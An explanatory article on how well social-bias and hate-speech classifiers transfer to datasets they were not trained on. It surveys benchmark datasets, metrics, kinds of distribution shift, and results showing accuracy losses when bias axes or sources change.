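# How well bias classifiers work on data they were not trained on, and why the list of bias axes limits them

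## What is a bias classifier, and what counts as out-of-distribution data?

A bias classifier is a model trained on labelled text to decide whether a text expresses social bias, and sometimes what kind. Social bias here means language that stereotypes, demeans or attacks people because they belong to a group. Bias axes are the categories these groups fall under, such as gender, race, religion, age or disability. A target group is a particular group on an axis, such as Muslims on the religion axis.

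A word list will catch most slurs, but stereotypes are harder to detect. Cignarella, Giachanou and Lefever (2025), in *Stereotype Detection in Natural Language Processing*, define stereotypes as widely repeated generalisations that assign fixed traits to people because of their group. They point out that stereotypes, unlike most hate speech, need no hostile words. The bias is often implied. Sap, Gabriel and colleagues (2019), in *Social Bias Frames*, give the example "we shouldn't lower our standards to hire more women", which most listeners take to mean that women candidates are less qualified.

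No single word identifies a biased sentence, so developers train a model on thousands of examples that people have labelled. The model's performance depends heavily on what those examples cover. Bias classifiers tend to score well on held-out text from their own dataset and worse on text from other sources. One suspected cause is the fixed list of bias axes in the training data.

### What goes in, what comes out, and who uses it

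A bias classifier takes a piece of text as input, such as a sentence, a social media post, a paragraph from a web page, or a chatbot's answer. The simplest kind estimates the probability, from 0 to 1, that the text is biased, and labels it biased if the estimate is above a threshold (often 0.5).

The other common form has one output per axis. *Evaluating LLMs for Detecting Demographic-Targeted Social Bias* (Majumdar, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses nine axes: gender identity, sexual orientation, disability, age, race or ethnicity, nationality, religion, socioeconomic status and physical appearance. Several outputs can be positive at once, so a joke about Black women can count as biased on both gender and race. The nine outputs can be reduced to a yes/no verdict by counting a text as biased if at least one is positive, but a yes alone doesn't show which axes were positive. A text that targets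 none of the nine axes counts as unbiased, even if it insults people for their occupation or the political party they support.

A general language model can do the same job without special training if the prompt describes the axes. A model used this way is called an LLM judge.

Bias classifiers have three main uses. One is filtering what people write. Sap and colleagues had in mind tools that flag posts for moderators or warn writers about an implication they may not have intended. Another is auditing training data. Language models learn from more web text than people could check, and Majumdar and colleagues add that manual review exposes readers to psychologically harmful material. The third is scoring the outputs of language models, either to compare models or to block a bad answer before a user reads it. In *ToxiGen*, Hartvigsen, Gabriel and colleagues (2022) call training new classifiers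 the main approach to keeping language models from producing toxic text. They warn that a classifier that reacts to any mention of a minority will block most text about that minority. Forum posts, web pages and machine-written answers read very differently, so a classifier trained for one of these uses will have to handle unfamiliar text when it is applied to another.

### One sentence, from label to prediction

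Cignarella and colleagues list "Older employees struggle with technology" as an age stereotype. If it were a post labelled with the procedure of Sap and colleagues, three crowdworkers would each answer whether it could offend anyone (yes, maybe or no), whether the author meant to offend, and whether it is lewd. A worker who thought it might offend would also say whether it targets a group, name the group, and write the implied stereotype in a few plain words, such as "older people are bad with computers". In Sap and colleagues' original collection, pairs of workers agreed on offensiveness 76% of the time. If two of the three found this post offensive and named older people, a majority vote would label it as biased on the axis of age. For a classifier with nine outputs, the label would be nine digits, with a 1 for age and 0 everywhere else.

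For training, software splits the sentence into word pieces and feeds them to a pretrained language model such as RoBERTa, which turns the sentence into a list of numbers. Nine small output units each convert that list into a probability. The penalty for an output that should be 1 is the negative logarithm of the probability. For an output that should be 0, it is the negative logarithm of one minus the probability. The age unit should return 1 for this sentence. If it returns 0.2 early in training, the penalty is −ln(0.2), or about 1.61. Once it returns 0.9, the penalty is about 0.11. The training program averages these penalties over all axes and texts and adjusts the model's weights to lower the average. Because some axes have far fewer examples than others, Majumdar and colleagues also try a version that counts errors on rare axes more heavily.

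The weights stay fixed after training. Suppose the classifier then receives the sentence "My grandfather's generation will never get the hang of smartphones," which shares almost no words with the training example. If the age unit returns 0.84, the classifier flags the sentence for age bias; if it returns 0.3, the sentence passes. The score depends on what the weights encode, which can't be determined from a low training penalty. They may encode something like "a group, plus a claim that its members cannot do something", or they may equally encode "a mention of old people". Hartvigsen and colleagues cite a finding that more than 93% of the mentions of Jewish people in Sap and colleagues' collection carry a toxic label. A classifier can do well on data like that by reacting to the mention alone.

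### The datasets that recur

Work on bias detection often uses the same few datasets. Three of those in the table below were originally made for detecting harmful text. The first is the Social Bias Inference Corpus, by Sap and colleagues. The second, ToxiGen, consists of sentences that Hartvigsen and colleagues generated with the language model GPT-3, with roughly equal numbers of toxic and benign statements about each group. For the third, *HateXplain*, Mathew, Saha and colleagues (2020) collected posts and had annotators mark the words behind each judgement. *Bi-Attention HateXplain* (2026), which trains a model on the same data, gives the number of posts as 20,000.

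The other six began as ways to measure or reduce bias in language models, which is a different task. *CrowS-Pairs* (Nangia, Vania and colleagues, 2020) gives a model two sentences that differ only in the group they name, and counts how often the model assigns the higher probability to the more stereotyping one. A model free of the stereotypes would do so half the time. *StereoSet* (Nadeem, Bethke and Reddy, 2020) keeps the group fixed and varies what the text says about it. *WinoQueer* (Felkner, Jang and colleagues, 2023) uses the paired design of *CrowS-Pairs* with stereotypes that LGBTQ+ people reported in a survey as having harmed them. *BBQ* (Parrish, Chen and colleagues, 2021) asks a model multiple-choice questions about two people and checks whether it relies on a stereotype when the text doesn't give enough information to answer. *RedditBias* (Barikeri, Lauscher and colleagues, 2021)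 searched Reddit for comments that link a group to a stereotype, to test and debias a dialogue model. *SeeGULL* (Jha, Davani and colleagues, 2023) used language models to generate stereotypes from around the world, then asked people in each region which ones they recognised.

| Dataset | Construction | Axes | Meaning of the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| StereoSet, Nadeem and colleagues | 16,995 crowd-written triplets | Gender, profession, race, religion | Stereotype, anti-stereotype or unrelated |
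| CrowS-Pairs, Nangia and colleagues | 1,508 crowd-written sentence pairs | Race, gender, sexual orientation, religion, age, nationality, disability, appearance, socioeconomic status | Which of the two sentences stereotypes more |
| Social Bias Inference Corpus, Sap and colleagues | 44,671 posts from Reddit, Twitter and hate sites | Open list; mostly gender and sexuality, race, culture | Could offend someone; group and implied stereotype in free text |
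| ToxiGen, Hartvigsen and colleagues | 274,186 sentences by GPT-3 | 13 groups: race, nationality, religion, gender, sexual orientation, disability | Toxic or benign, according to the prompt; human ratings for a subset |
| RedditBias, Barikeri and colleagues | 11,873 Reddit comments from keyword searches | Gender, race, religion, queerness | Expresses a negative stereotype or does not |
| BBQ, Parrish and colleagues | 58,492 questions from 325 author-written templates | The same nine as CrowS-Pairs, plus race combined with gender and with socioeconomic status | The correct answer to the question |
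| WinoQueer, Felkner and colleagues | 45,540 sentence pairs from 11 templates and a survey | Sexual orientation, gender identity | Which sentence names the LGBTQ+ group |
| SeeGULL, Jha and colleagues | 7,750 pairs of an identity and an attribute | Nationality; US and Indian states | At least one of three regional annotators knows it as a stereotype |
| HateXplain, Mathew and colleagues | About 20,000 posts | Several, among them gender, sexual orientation, race, religion | Hateful, offensive or normal; target community |

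Nadeem and colleagues left out a training set because training a language model on StereoSet would defeat the purpose of using it to measure the model's bias. Nangia and colleagues likewise collected only test data. Their objection concerns the language models under test, so it does not rule out using the sentences to train a separate classifier, as later researchers have done. Majumdar and colleagues join each StereoSet context to its stereotype and label the result biased, then join it to the anti-stereotype and label that unbiased. From BBQ they take the version of each story that gives enough information to answer the question, and append the answer. From CrowS-Pairs they keep only the more stereotyping sentence, since its partner may be biased too, which leaves no unbiased examples from that dataset. A sentence that was originally marked only as more stereotyping than its partner is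 now labeled biased. SeeGULL would need more work, because its entries are pairs of terms, such as "Italian" and "gangsters", rather than sentences.

Two features of these datasets affect how well a classifier works on data it was not trained on. The first is repetitive text. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models*, observe that templates give researchers control but reduce linguistic variety. WinoQueer, for example, builds its 45,540 pairs from 11 templates. The second is the source of the bias axes. The nine categories in CrowS-Pairs and in BBQ come mostly from the characteristics that the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission protects, so the usual list of axes reflects one country's employment law. *BanglaBBQ* (2026), which adapts BBQ to Bangladesh, cites Korean, Chinese and Pakistani versions as evidence that a new culture needs its own bias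 dimensions.

### Four numbers from one table of counts

Suppose a classifier reads 1,000 texts, of which 200 are biased. The prevalence, or share of texts that are biased, is 20%.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biased texts | 160 | 40 | 200 |
| Unbiased texts | 80 | 720 | 800 |

Recall is the share of biased texts that the classifier flags (160 of 200, or 0.80). The false positive rate is the share of unbiased texts that it flags (80 of 800, or 0.10). Precision is the share of flagged texts that are biased (160 of 240, or 0.67). Recall and the false positive rate each use one row of the table, but precision uses both, so it depends on how common biased texts are in the data.

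The F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is low if either of them is low. For the biased class it is 2 × 0.67 × 0.80 / (0.67 + 0.80), or about 0.73. The same formula for the unbiased class, with precision 720/760 and recall 720/800, gives about 0.92. Macro-F1 is the average of the two, about 0.83. It is useful because it is low for a classifier that never flags anything. On these 1,000 texts, such a classifier is right 80% of the time, but its F1 on the biased class is 0 and its macro-F1 is 0.44.

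When a classifier has one output per axis, researchers usually compute an F1 score for each axis and average the scores. Physical appearance then has the same weight as gender, even if it has very few examples, and a single neglected axis can noticeably lower the average.

### Three ways for data to differ

In-distribution data come from the same source and process as the training data. Out-of-distribution data come from a different source or process. Even a very broad benchmark can be in-distribution. Majumdar and colleagues pool twelve datasets, train on about half of the pool, and test on the rest after removing test texts that nearly duplicate a training text. Because both halves draw on the same twelve sources, the test cannot show how well the classifier would work on data from another source. In StereoSet, Nadeem and colleagues separate the data slightly more by sharing no target terms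 between the development and test sets, but the axes and style of writing are the same in both.

The differences between two collections of texts can be described with four distributions, where x is a text and y is its label, biased or unbiased. Here p(x) describes how often each text appears, p(y) is the share of each label, p(x|y) describes what biased and unbiased texts look like, and p(y|x) is the probability that a given text has a given label.

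Covariate shift means that p(x) changes while p(y|x) stays the same. For example, a classifier trained on short crowd-written sentences is applied to long forum comments, but annotators would still judge any given text the same way.

Label shift means that p(y), the share of each label, changes while p(x|y), the distribution of text within each label, stays the same. Annotators marked about 45% of the posts in the Social Bias Inference Corpus as offensive. On a whole platform the share may be under 4%, according to an estimate of toxic content that Sap and colleagues cite. Moving a classifier from the corpus to the platform would be a case of label shift if offensive and harmless posts each read the same in both places.

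Concept shift means that p(y|x) changes because the labelling rule changes. For example, "Asians are good at math" is a stereotype under StereoSet's definition, but RedditBias annotators looked only for negative stereotypes and would presumably not have labelled it as biased.

Label shift also changes p(y|x), which can make it look like concept shift. Suppose a phrase is four times as common in biased texts as in unbiased ones. If half of all texts are biased, a text with that phrase is biased with probability 0.80. If only 5% are biased, the probability drops to about 0.17. Annotators would still label each text the same way, but a classifier that still returns 0.80 now greatly overestimates the probability of bias.

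A missing axis does not fit neatly under any one of the three kinds of shift. If the training data contain no texts about age, such texts are an extreme case of covariate shift, because p(x) was zero for them during training. Even if the labelling rule is unchanged, the classifier had no examples from which to learn how it applies to them. If the training data do contain texts about an axis but the labelling scheme omits it, the result is concept shift. For example, a sentence that calls software developers nerdy is a stereotype in StereoSet, where profession is an axis, but is unbiased by definition under the nine-axis scheme of Majumdar and colleagues. A classifier trained on that label would learn to treat the sentence as unbiased, and collecting more sentences about software developers would not fix this unless someone also changed the labels.

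## How much accuracy do bias classifiers lose on other datasets?

*HEARTS* (King, Wu and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned ALBERT-V2, a small language model with about 12 million parameters, to decide whether an English sentence contains a stereotype. This classifier has been tested more widely than most, on both related datasets and ordinary web text.

King and colleagues started from the Multi-Grain Stereotype Dataset (MGSD), which merges StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs into 51,867 sentences. About 45% of these concern nationality, and almost none carry an LGBTQ+ label. To widen the coverage, they built two more sets. The LGBTQ+ set starts from 1,088 stereotypes in WinoQueer. The nationality set starts from 690 phrases in SeeGULL, which a language model turned into sentences, and it covers African nationalities more fully than MGSD does. GPT-4 then wrote a neutral and a nonsensical version of each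 stereotype in these two sets, bringing them to 3,264 and 2,070 sentences. In the combined data, about a third of the sentences count as stereotypes.

### One classifier on three datasets

King and colleagues fine-tuned four copies of ALBERT-V2, one on each of the three datasets and one on all three combined. They trained each copy on 80% of its data and tested it on the remaining 20% of every dataset. The scores below are macro-F1, from 0 to 100. A third of the sentences are stereotyping, so a classifier that never flags anything would score 40, and one that guesses by coin flip would score about 49.

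| Training data | Tested on MGSD | Tested on the LGBTQ+ set | Tested on the nationality set |
|---|---|---|---|
| MGSD | 79.7 | 74.7 | 75.9 |
| LGBTQ+ set | 60.0 | 97.3 | 70.7 |
| Nationality set | 63.1 | 66.8 | 88.4 |
| All three | 80.2 | 97.4 | 87.3 |

The MGSD classifier scores 79.7 on its own test set, 74.7 on the LGBTQ+ set and 75.9 on the nationality set. These drops of about 5 and 4 points understate the loss, because the three tests differ in difficulty. A classifier trained on the LGBTQ+ set scores 97.3 on that set, and one trained on the nationality set scores 88.4 on its own. The MGSD classifier falls 22.6 points short of the first on LGBTQ+ sentences, an axis its training data barely cover, and 12.5 points short of the second on nationality, an axis they cover heavily.

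Classifiers trained on the two smaller datasets also do poorly on MGSD. The one trained on LGBTQ+ sentences scores 60.0 and the one trained on nationality sentences scores 63.1, which is 19.7 and 16.6 points below the classifier trained on MGSD. Possible reasons are that each small dataset covers only one axis, has roughly 2,600 or 1,700 training sentences compared with MGSD's 41,500, and consists mostly of machine-written text.

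Training one classifier on all three datasets removes nearly all of the loss. Compared with a classifier trained only on the dataset being tested, it does as well or better on MGSD and the LGBTQ+ set, and scores 1.1 points lower on the nationality set. This is useful for anyone whose texts resemble one of the three datasets, but it isn't evidence of how well the classifier would work on a fourth, because the test texts come from the same datasets as the training texts.

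### Why the 22.6 points probably overstate the effect of the missing axis

Other results from the same experiment make it doubtful that the difference between 22.6 and 12.5 points is due to a missing axis.

As a baseline, King and colleagues trained a much simpler model whose only input is the words in a sentence, weighted by rarity, without their order. Trained and tested on MGSD, it scores 65.7, which is 14 points below ALBERT-V2. On the LGBTQ+ set, also used for both training and testing, it scores 95.6, less than 2 points below ALBERT-V2. Since the baseline does so well there without word order, the stereotypes in the LGBTQ+ set can probably be identified by their vocabulary alone.

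GPT-4 was instructed to write the neutral version of a sentence by replacing a negative or stereotypical word with a neutral or positive one, and the nonsensical version by inserting a random word that made no sense in context. So "LGBTQ people are abnormal" became "LGBTQ people are unique" and "LGBTQ people are teacups". A model can score well on such data by learning which flattering adjectives GPT-4 tends to use and which nouns never describe people. King and colleagues also mention no rule for keeping all three versions of a sentence together when splitting the data into training and test sets, so a test sentence may have nearly identical versions in the training data.

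The MGSD classifier could not have learned these regularities, so some of its 22.6-point loss comes from GPT-4's choice of words. Only the rest can come from unfamiliar stereotypes about LGBTQ+ people. The nationality set was built the same way, but the word-count model reaches only 82.0 on it, so the problem seems milder there.

The difference between the two axes also depends on the model. The next table gives the same calculation for the other models that King and colleagues trained on MGSD. Each loss is how far the model scores below the same kind of model trained on the target set.

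| Model | Loss on the LGBTQ+ set | Loss on the nationality set |
|---|---|---|
| ALBERT-V2 | 22.6 | 12.5 |
| DistilBERT | 22.5 | 16.8 |
| BERT | 20.0 | 19.7 |
| Word counts | 42.4 | 14.7 |

BERT, the largest of the four models, loses no more accuracy on the barely covered axis than on the heavily covered one. The two test sets have only about 650 and 410 sentences, so chance alone could move a score by 3 or 4 points, but the difference between ALBERT-V2 and BERT on nationality is larger than that.

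The amount of training text on an axis is also a poor guide to a model's score on that axis. In the pooled data, LGBTQ+ sentences make up 5.7% and gender sentences 11%, yet the pooled ALBERT-V2 scores 96.5 on LGBTQ+ stereotypes and 65.4 on gender stereotypes. It is safer to conclude only that these three language models lose between about 12 and 23 points when they move from MGSD to a neighbouring dataset. Measuring how much of that loss comes from the axis would take an experiment that changes only the axis.

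### The same classifier on ordinary web text

All of these test sentences come from datasets built to measure bias. In *Textual Data Bias Detection and Mitigation*, Görge, Gannamaneni and colleagues (2025) tested the pooled ALBERT-V2 classifier on text that was not written to measure bias, to compare it with their own stereotype detector. The text came from Small Heap, a collection of 50 million tokens from web pages, news and English Wikipedia that resembles the training data of a large language model.

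The classifier correctly labeled 93.4% of 237 sentences from StereoSet and 58.2% of 134 sentences from Small Heap. Its macro-F1 fell from 91.4 to 55.7.

The classifier's errors can be estimated from the published accuracy, precision and recall. It found about 23 of the 30 stereotyping sentences and wrongly flagged about 49 of the other 104. So its main failure on web text was false alarms, and answering "no" every time would have been more accurate, at about 77%. Some of the false alarms may be near misses, since the annotators found another kind of harmful language in 25 of the sentences they did not count as stereotyping.

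With 134 sentences, the margin of error on 58.2% is about 8 points either way, so the true figure could be as low as 50% or as high as 66%. Sampling error alone cannot explain a fall of 35 points.

The choice of sentences matters more. Stereotypes are rare in ordinary text, so a small random sample would have contained very few. Görge and colleagues therefore ran four models, including ALBERT-V2, over 10,000 random sentences. They picked 30 sentences that no model flagged, 30 flagged by one model, 30 by two, 30 by three and 20 by all four, and later dropped six as incomplete or unclear. The models disagreed on 90 of the original 140 sentences, so at least one model was wrong on each of those. A random sample would consist mostly of sentences that no model flags, and the classifier's accuracy on it would probably be much higher than 58.2%.

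The sample does allow a comparison between detectors on the same hard sentences. Görge and colleagues gave Qwen-2.5-7B, a general language model, a step-by-step prompt for finding stereotypes. It scored 93.4% on StereoSet, the same as ALBERT-V2, and 68.7% on Small Heap. Perspective API, a commercial tool for scoring comments, fell from 83.7% to 67.2%, with a threshold tuned to each dataset. It was not used to select the sentences. Since all three detectors did worse on Small Heap, the sample itself is probably harder. ALBERT-V2 lost the most accuracy, which suggests that its training also contributed, although it scored only 10 points below Qwen on Small Heap, not much more than the margin of error.

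The starting figure of 93.4% also needs correcting, because the classifier may have seen many of the 237 test sentences during training. Görge and colleagues selected them from the public StereoSet files, and the classifier's training data include most of the StereoSet sentences in MGSD. They also removed anti-stereotypes, stereotypes about professions and sentences with conceptual flaws, which left the easier task of telling clear stereotypes from unrelated sentences. A fairer baseline is the pooled classifier's macro-F1 of 81.5 on the held-out sentences of King and colleagues. The drop from that baseline to 55.7 is about 26 points, compared with 36 from the StereoSet sample.

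Even the corrected loss has several causes. Sentences from news and web pages differ in style from crowd-written ones. Stereotypes make up 23% of the Small Heap sample but 34% of the training data. Görge and colleagues also used a different labelling rule, counting a sentence as stereotyping even if it only quoted a stereotype.

### Other classifiers show similar losses and different errors

The classifier that Hartvigsen and colleagues trained on ToxiGen, their collection of sentences generated by GPT-3, has a similar record. *BiasGuard* (Fan, Chen and Liu, 2025) compares it with other bias detectors on five datasets and reports accuracy and the rate of wrong positive predictions. If that rate is a share of all texts, as seems likely from the numbers, the remaining errors must be biased texts that the classifier missed.

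| Test data | Correct (%) | Wrongly flagged (%) | Missed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToxiGen | 90.30 | 0.25 | 9.45 |
| Gab Hate Corpus | 60.25 | 4.85 | 34.90 |
| Social Bias Inference Corpus | 55.60 | 38.40 | 6.00 |
| RedditBias | 53.50 | 15.10 | 31.40 |
| Implicit Toxicity | 41.30 | 4.35 | 54.35 |

The classifier's accuracy is 30 to 49 points lower on other datasets than on ToxiGen. On Implicit Toxicity, where the reader has to infer the bias, it misses more than half of all texts. On the Social Bias Inference Corpus, it misses few texts but wrongly flags 38%. A lower threshold would reduce the misses on Implicit Toxicity but increase the false alarms on the Social Bias Inference Corpus, so no single adjustment would fix both.

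These accuracies are not directly comparable because each depends on the share of biased texts in its test set. An accuracy of 53.5% may be better or worse than guessing, depending on that share. The 90.3% may also be inflated, because Fan and colleagues set aside their own portion of ToxiGen for testing, and the older classifier may have trained on some of it.

The comparison included four guard models, which flag unsafe inputs or outputs of an AI system against a list of harm categories. None of them exceeded 61% on any of the five datasets. The ToxiGen classifier scores much higher than the guard models on ToxiGen, but performs about as well as they do on the other datasets. A developer who tested only on ToxiGen would conclude that it was far better than the alternatives.

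The classifier that does best on one dataset can therefore fail on another. *LLM BiasScope* (Ghosh and Werner, 2026) tested four classifiers to find a bias detector for a website that compares chatbots. The first test used CrowS-Pairs and counted how often each classifier gave the more stereotyping sentence of a pair the higher score. A toxicity classifier called toxic-bert did best at 69.3%, and none of the others exceeded 57.3%, where chance would give 50%. But on the 1,000 test sentences of BABE, a media bias dataset, toxic-bert labelled every sentence biased, so its accuracy of 55.9% was just the share of biased sentences in the data. Another of the four, bias-detector, was right on 85.2% of the same sentences, and Ghosh and Werner chose it for the website.

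CrowS-Pairs and BABE differ in what they count as bias and in the kind of answer they require. A classifier can rank the two sentences in a CrowS-Pairs pair correctly without a sensible threshold, but it needs one to label the single sentences in BABE. A classifier that ranks pairs well can therefore still be useless as a filter.

### Hate speech researchers found this earlier

Research on hate speech and online abuse, a neighbouring field with older datasets, had already reached the same finding by the end of the 2010s. *On Cross-Dataset Generalization in Automatic Detection of Online Abuse* (Nejadgholi and Kiritchenko, 2020) cites van Aken and colleagues (2018) and Wiegand and colleagues (2019) for the observation that models do well when tested within one dataset but transfer poorly to others.

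Their own experiment shows how an average can conceal the problem. They fine-tuned BERT on about 160,000 comments from Wikipedia discussion pages, which crowdworkers had labelled toxic or normal, and tested it on tweets from two other datasets. Macro-F1 was about 0.89 on Wikipedia and about 0.89 on the tweets, so on that measure nothing was lost. But the share of offensive tweets that the classifier caught varied enormously by type:

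| Type of tweet | Number of tweets | Flagged as toxic |
|---|---|---|
| Abusive | 27,150 | 94% |
| Hateful | 4,965 | 62% |
| Racist | 1,976 | 35% |
| Sexist | 3,430 | 26% |

The classifier transferred to general rudeness, which Wikipedia's definition of toxicity covers, but it missed about two-thirds of the racist tweets and three-quarters of the sexist ones. Those are the tweets that matter for a bias classifier. A single score across all offensive tweets would not have shown this failure, because 72% of them are abusive tweets, which are mostly rude in general terms.

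Nejadgholi and Kiritchenko also tried changing the training data. Tripling a balanced training set from 10,000 to 30,000 comments did not change the results. Removing normal comments on topics peculiar to Wikipedia, such as page edits and deletions, helped slightly. The classifier then caught 40% of racist tweets, up from 35%, and 30% of sexist tweets, up from 26%, and it did no worse on Wikipedia comments.

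Newer and larger models have reduced the loss in some cases. In *xList-Hate*, Girón, Miralles and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned hate speech detectors on three datasets and tested each detector on five. They measured AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen hateful text gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The table lists the AUC on the training dataset's test split and the average over the other four datasets.

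| Training data | BERT | Gemma 3 27B | Mistral 24B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring Hate Speech | 0.869 → 0.742 | 0.913 → 0.889 | 0.912 → 0.910 |
| HateXplain | 0.866 → 0.688 | 0.915 → 0.864 | 0.924 → 0.658 |
| Stormfront | 0.845 → 0.665 | 0.950 → 0.862 | 0.934 → 0.809 |

BERT, a 2018 model with about 110 million parameters, loses between 0.13 and 0.18, while Gemma 3, with 27 billion parameters, loses between 0.02 and 0.09. The training data matter at least as much as the model. Mistral loses almost nothing when trained on Measuring Hate Speech, which is the largest of the three datasets and covers a wide range of targets. Every model in the table transfers less well when trained on Stormfront, which consists of posts from a single white supremacist forum, than when trained on Measuring Hate Speech.

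Mistral's drop from 0.924 to 0.658 after training on HateXplain is harder to interpret. A smaller, 7-billion-parameter Mistral model averaged 0.862 on other datasets after the same training, so the larger model's drop may be due to an unlucky training run. The larger model scored among the highest of all the models trained on HateXplain when tested on that dataset's own test data, so that test alone would not have revealed the problem.

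These losses look milder than those of ALBERT-V2 or the ToxiGen classifier partly because AUC measures only how well a detector ranks texts. Girón and colleagues chose AUC because a user can reset the threshold with a small amount of new labelled data. Without such data, the user has to keep the old threshold, and the detector can flag far too many or far too few texts even if its AUC has barely changed.

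## Why does a classifier miss bias on axes it was not trained on?

We cannot separate the effect of a missing axis from the effect of GPT-4's wording in King and colleagues' results. This section first explains why a classifier misses bias on an axis it was not trained on, then turns to a hate speech experiment that comes closer to separating the two effects.

### From missing examples to missed bias

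Training adjusts a classifier's weights to lower its average loss on the training texts, and its answers on other texts don't affect that loss. If no training text is about age, two sets of weights can have the same loss and still give opposite answers for "Older employees struggle with technology". The pretrained model and chance then determine which set training produces.

A classifier with one output per axis cannot report age bias if it has no output for age. At best, the output for a related axis such as disability responds, and the text is flagged under the wrong axis. *The "10th Juror"* (2026) describes a system that screens bureaucratic text for nine categories of bias. Each category has its own "juror" (a prompted copy of the language model Gemini 2.5 Pro) and a watchlist of words. When the juror and watchlist for one category were removed, the other eight still averaged an F1 of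 0.807 on texts from that category. They often detected the negative framing but failed to identify the category. A small classifier would probably flag fewer of these texts, because Gemini's general training presumably covered the missing category.

A yes/no classifier doesn't have to name the axis of bias, so it can flag age bias without having been trained on it if the wording resembles bias it has seen. It has a good chance of flagging "Old people are a burden on the rest of us", since people say the same about immigrants, but a much worse chance of flagging "My grandfather's generation will never get the hang of smartphones". The group, the claim about the group, or both can be new to the classifier. *Compositional Generalisation for Explainable Hate Speech Detection* (2025) tests these cases separately, pairing unseen targets with familiar hateful expressions, familiar targets with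 unseen expressions, and unseen targets with unseen expressions. When an axis is missing from the training data, the group and the claim will often both be new, because stereotypes about age differ from stereotypes about religion.

The outcome is worse if the training data contain age stereotypes that annotators labelled "unbiased" because age was not on their list. The classifier then learns to miss age bias, and a more capable model will learn this more thoroughly. This can easily happen by accident when a developer combines datasets. If annotators checked one set of posts only for racism, any posts in it that are sexist but not racist are labelled "unbiased", and the combined data will include those labels.

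An axis can also be on the list but have very few training examples. *Hate Lingo* (ElSherief, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2018) collected hateful tweets by searching for known hate terms and filtering the results. Its 13 terms for gender produced 13,272 tweets, while its 147 terms for nationality produced 81. With a few additions from other sources, the final set of 29,086 tweets attacking individuals has 13,289 on gender and 83 on nationality. A classifier trained on this set would nominally cover nationality but would have very few examples to learn from.

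### What a missing axis does to overall recall

If each biased text belongs to one axis, a classifier's overall recall is a weighted average:

overall recall = sum over axes of (share of biased texts on the axis × recall on the axis)

Suppose a classifier's recall is 0.85 on the axes that its training data cover and 0.35 on the others. If 40% of the biased texts fall on uncovered axes, overall recall is 0.60 × 0.85 + 0.40 × 0.35 = 0.65. The same classifier would have an overall recall of 0.80 if only 10% did, and 0.50 if 70% did. A test set with the same axes as the training data would give 0.85 and would not show the lower recall on other axes.

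We can also use the formula to estimate roughly which improvements help most. In the 40% case, raising recall on the covered axes from 0.85 to 0.95 adds 0.06 to total recall. Raising recall on the uncovered axes from 0.35 to 0.60, which is still poor, adds 0.10.

*PersonaHate* (2026) reports the recall of the guard model Llama Guard 3 on HateBenchSet, a collection of texts that language models wrote about various identity groups.

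| Category | Texts | Recall (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Religion | 1,663 | 85.1 |
| Origin | 1,157 | 82.7 |
| Disability | 1,167 | 81.2 |
| Race | 1,578 | 79.5 |
| Gender | 1,362 | 77.3 |
| Sexuality | 911 | 73.0 |
| All | 7,838 | 80.6 |

Weighting each recall by its number of texts gives 80.3%, close to the reported 80.6%. The two differ slightly because these counts include harmless texts, while the proper weights count only hateful ones. If recall within each category stayed the same, this model's overall recall would be between 73.0% and 85.1% for any mix of categories. The mix matters much more for a classifier whose recall on some axis is 35%.

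### A theoretical limit on the error

Ben-David and colleagues proved a general result about moving a classifier between two sources of data in *A Theory of Learning from Different Domains* (2010). Leaving out a term for sampling error, it is:

error on new data ≤ error on training source + ½ × divergence + joint error

The first term on the right is the classifier's error on fresh texts from the training source. The second term, half the divergence, is the largest possible difference between how often two classifiers of the kind being trained disagree on the training source and how often they disagree on the new data. The joint error is the lowest sum of errors on the two sources that any single classifier of this kind could achieve.

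New texts about an axis missing from the training data raise the divergence. Suppose the new data match the training source except that 10% of the texts are about age. A flexible family of models will contain two classifiers that disagree on every text about age and agree on all the others, so half the divergence is 0.10. If the error on the training source is 0.08 and the joint error is 0.02, the upper bound on the error on the new data is 0.08 + 0.10 + 0.02 = 0.20.

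If annotators labelled texts that are biased on some axis as "unbiased", the joint error rises instead. Suppose age stereotypes make up 5% of the texts in both the training data and the data the classifier is used on, and the training labels call them unbiased while the classifier's users call them biased. Any answer the classifier gives for these texts is wrong on one dataset or the other, so the joint error is at least 0.05. Adding more texts labelled the same way would not lower it.

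In both examples the error on the training source stays the same, so a held-out test from that source would not reveal the problem. But the bound is only an upper limit. Under it, the classifier could get every age text wrong, but it could also get them all right if its pretrained model already represents age stereotypes in a useful way. Experiments are needed to find out how often that happens.

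### An experiment that changes the target and keeps the sources

In *How Hate Speech Varies by Target Identity*, Yoder, Ng and colleagues (2022) varied little besides the target of the text. They used four datasets in which annotators had recorded whom each hateful post attacked: the Social Bias Inference Corpus, HateXplain, Civil Comments (comments on news sites), and a collection of YouTube, Twitter and Reddit comments. From these they built a separate corpus for each of ten target groups, such as women, Jews, or Muslims and Arabs. Each corpus drew its hate speech equally from the four datasets, and 30% of its texts were hateful, so differences in platform, annotation rules or prevalence cannot explain much of the result.

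Yoder and colleagues then fine-tuned DistilBERT, a compact version of BERT, on each corpus and tested it on all of them. They did this five times and averaged the scores. F1 on the hateful class was often over 70 when the training and test groups matched, but often fell below 40 when they did not.

An F1 score below 40 is very low for this test. Since 30% of the texts are hateful, a classifier that flagged everything would have 30% precision and 100% recall, for an F1 of 46. The transferred classifiers scored lower than that, so they must have missed many of the hateful texts. If 70% of a classifier's flags were correct, an F1 below 40 would mean it found fewer than 28% of the hateful texts.

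Yoder and colleagues also merged the posts into three larger corpora, one for each axis (race and ethnicity, religion, and gender and sexuality). A classifier trained on one corpus and tested on another sometimes lost almost half of its F1 score. Transfer was worst from race or religion to gender and sexuality, and less bad between race and religion. Yoder and colleagues suggest that this is because attacks on race and religion overlap, as when people conflate Muslims with Arabs or attack Jews on both grounds.

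Two further results suggest that classifiers struggle with a change of axis in particular, rather than with any change of target. Classifiers trained on groups from the same axis had similar patterns of scores across the ten tests. And when Yoder and colleagues divided the posts by social power, into attacks on marginalised groups and attacks on dominant ones such as men or Christians, performance dropped less between the two sets than it did between axes.

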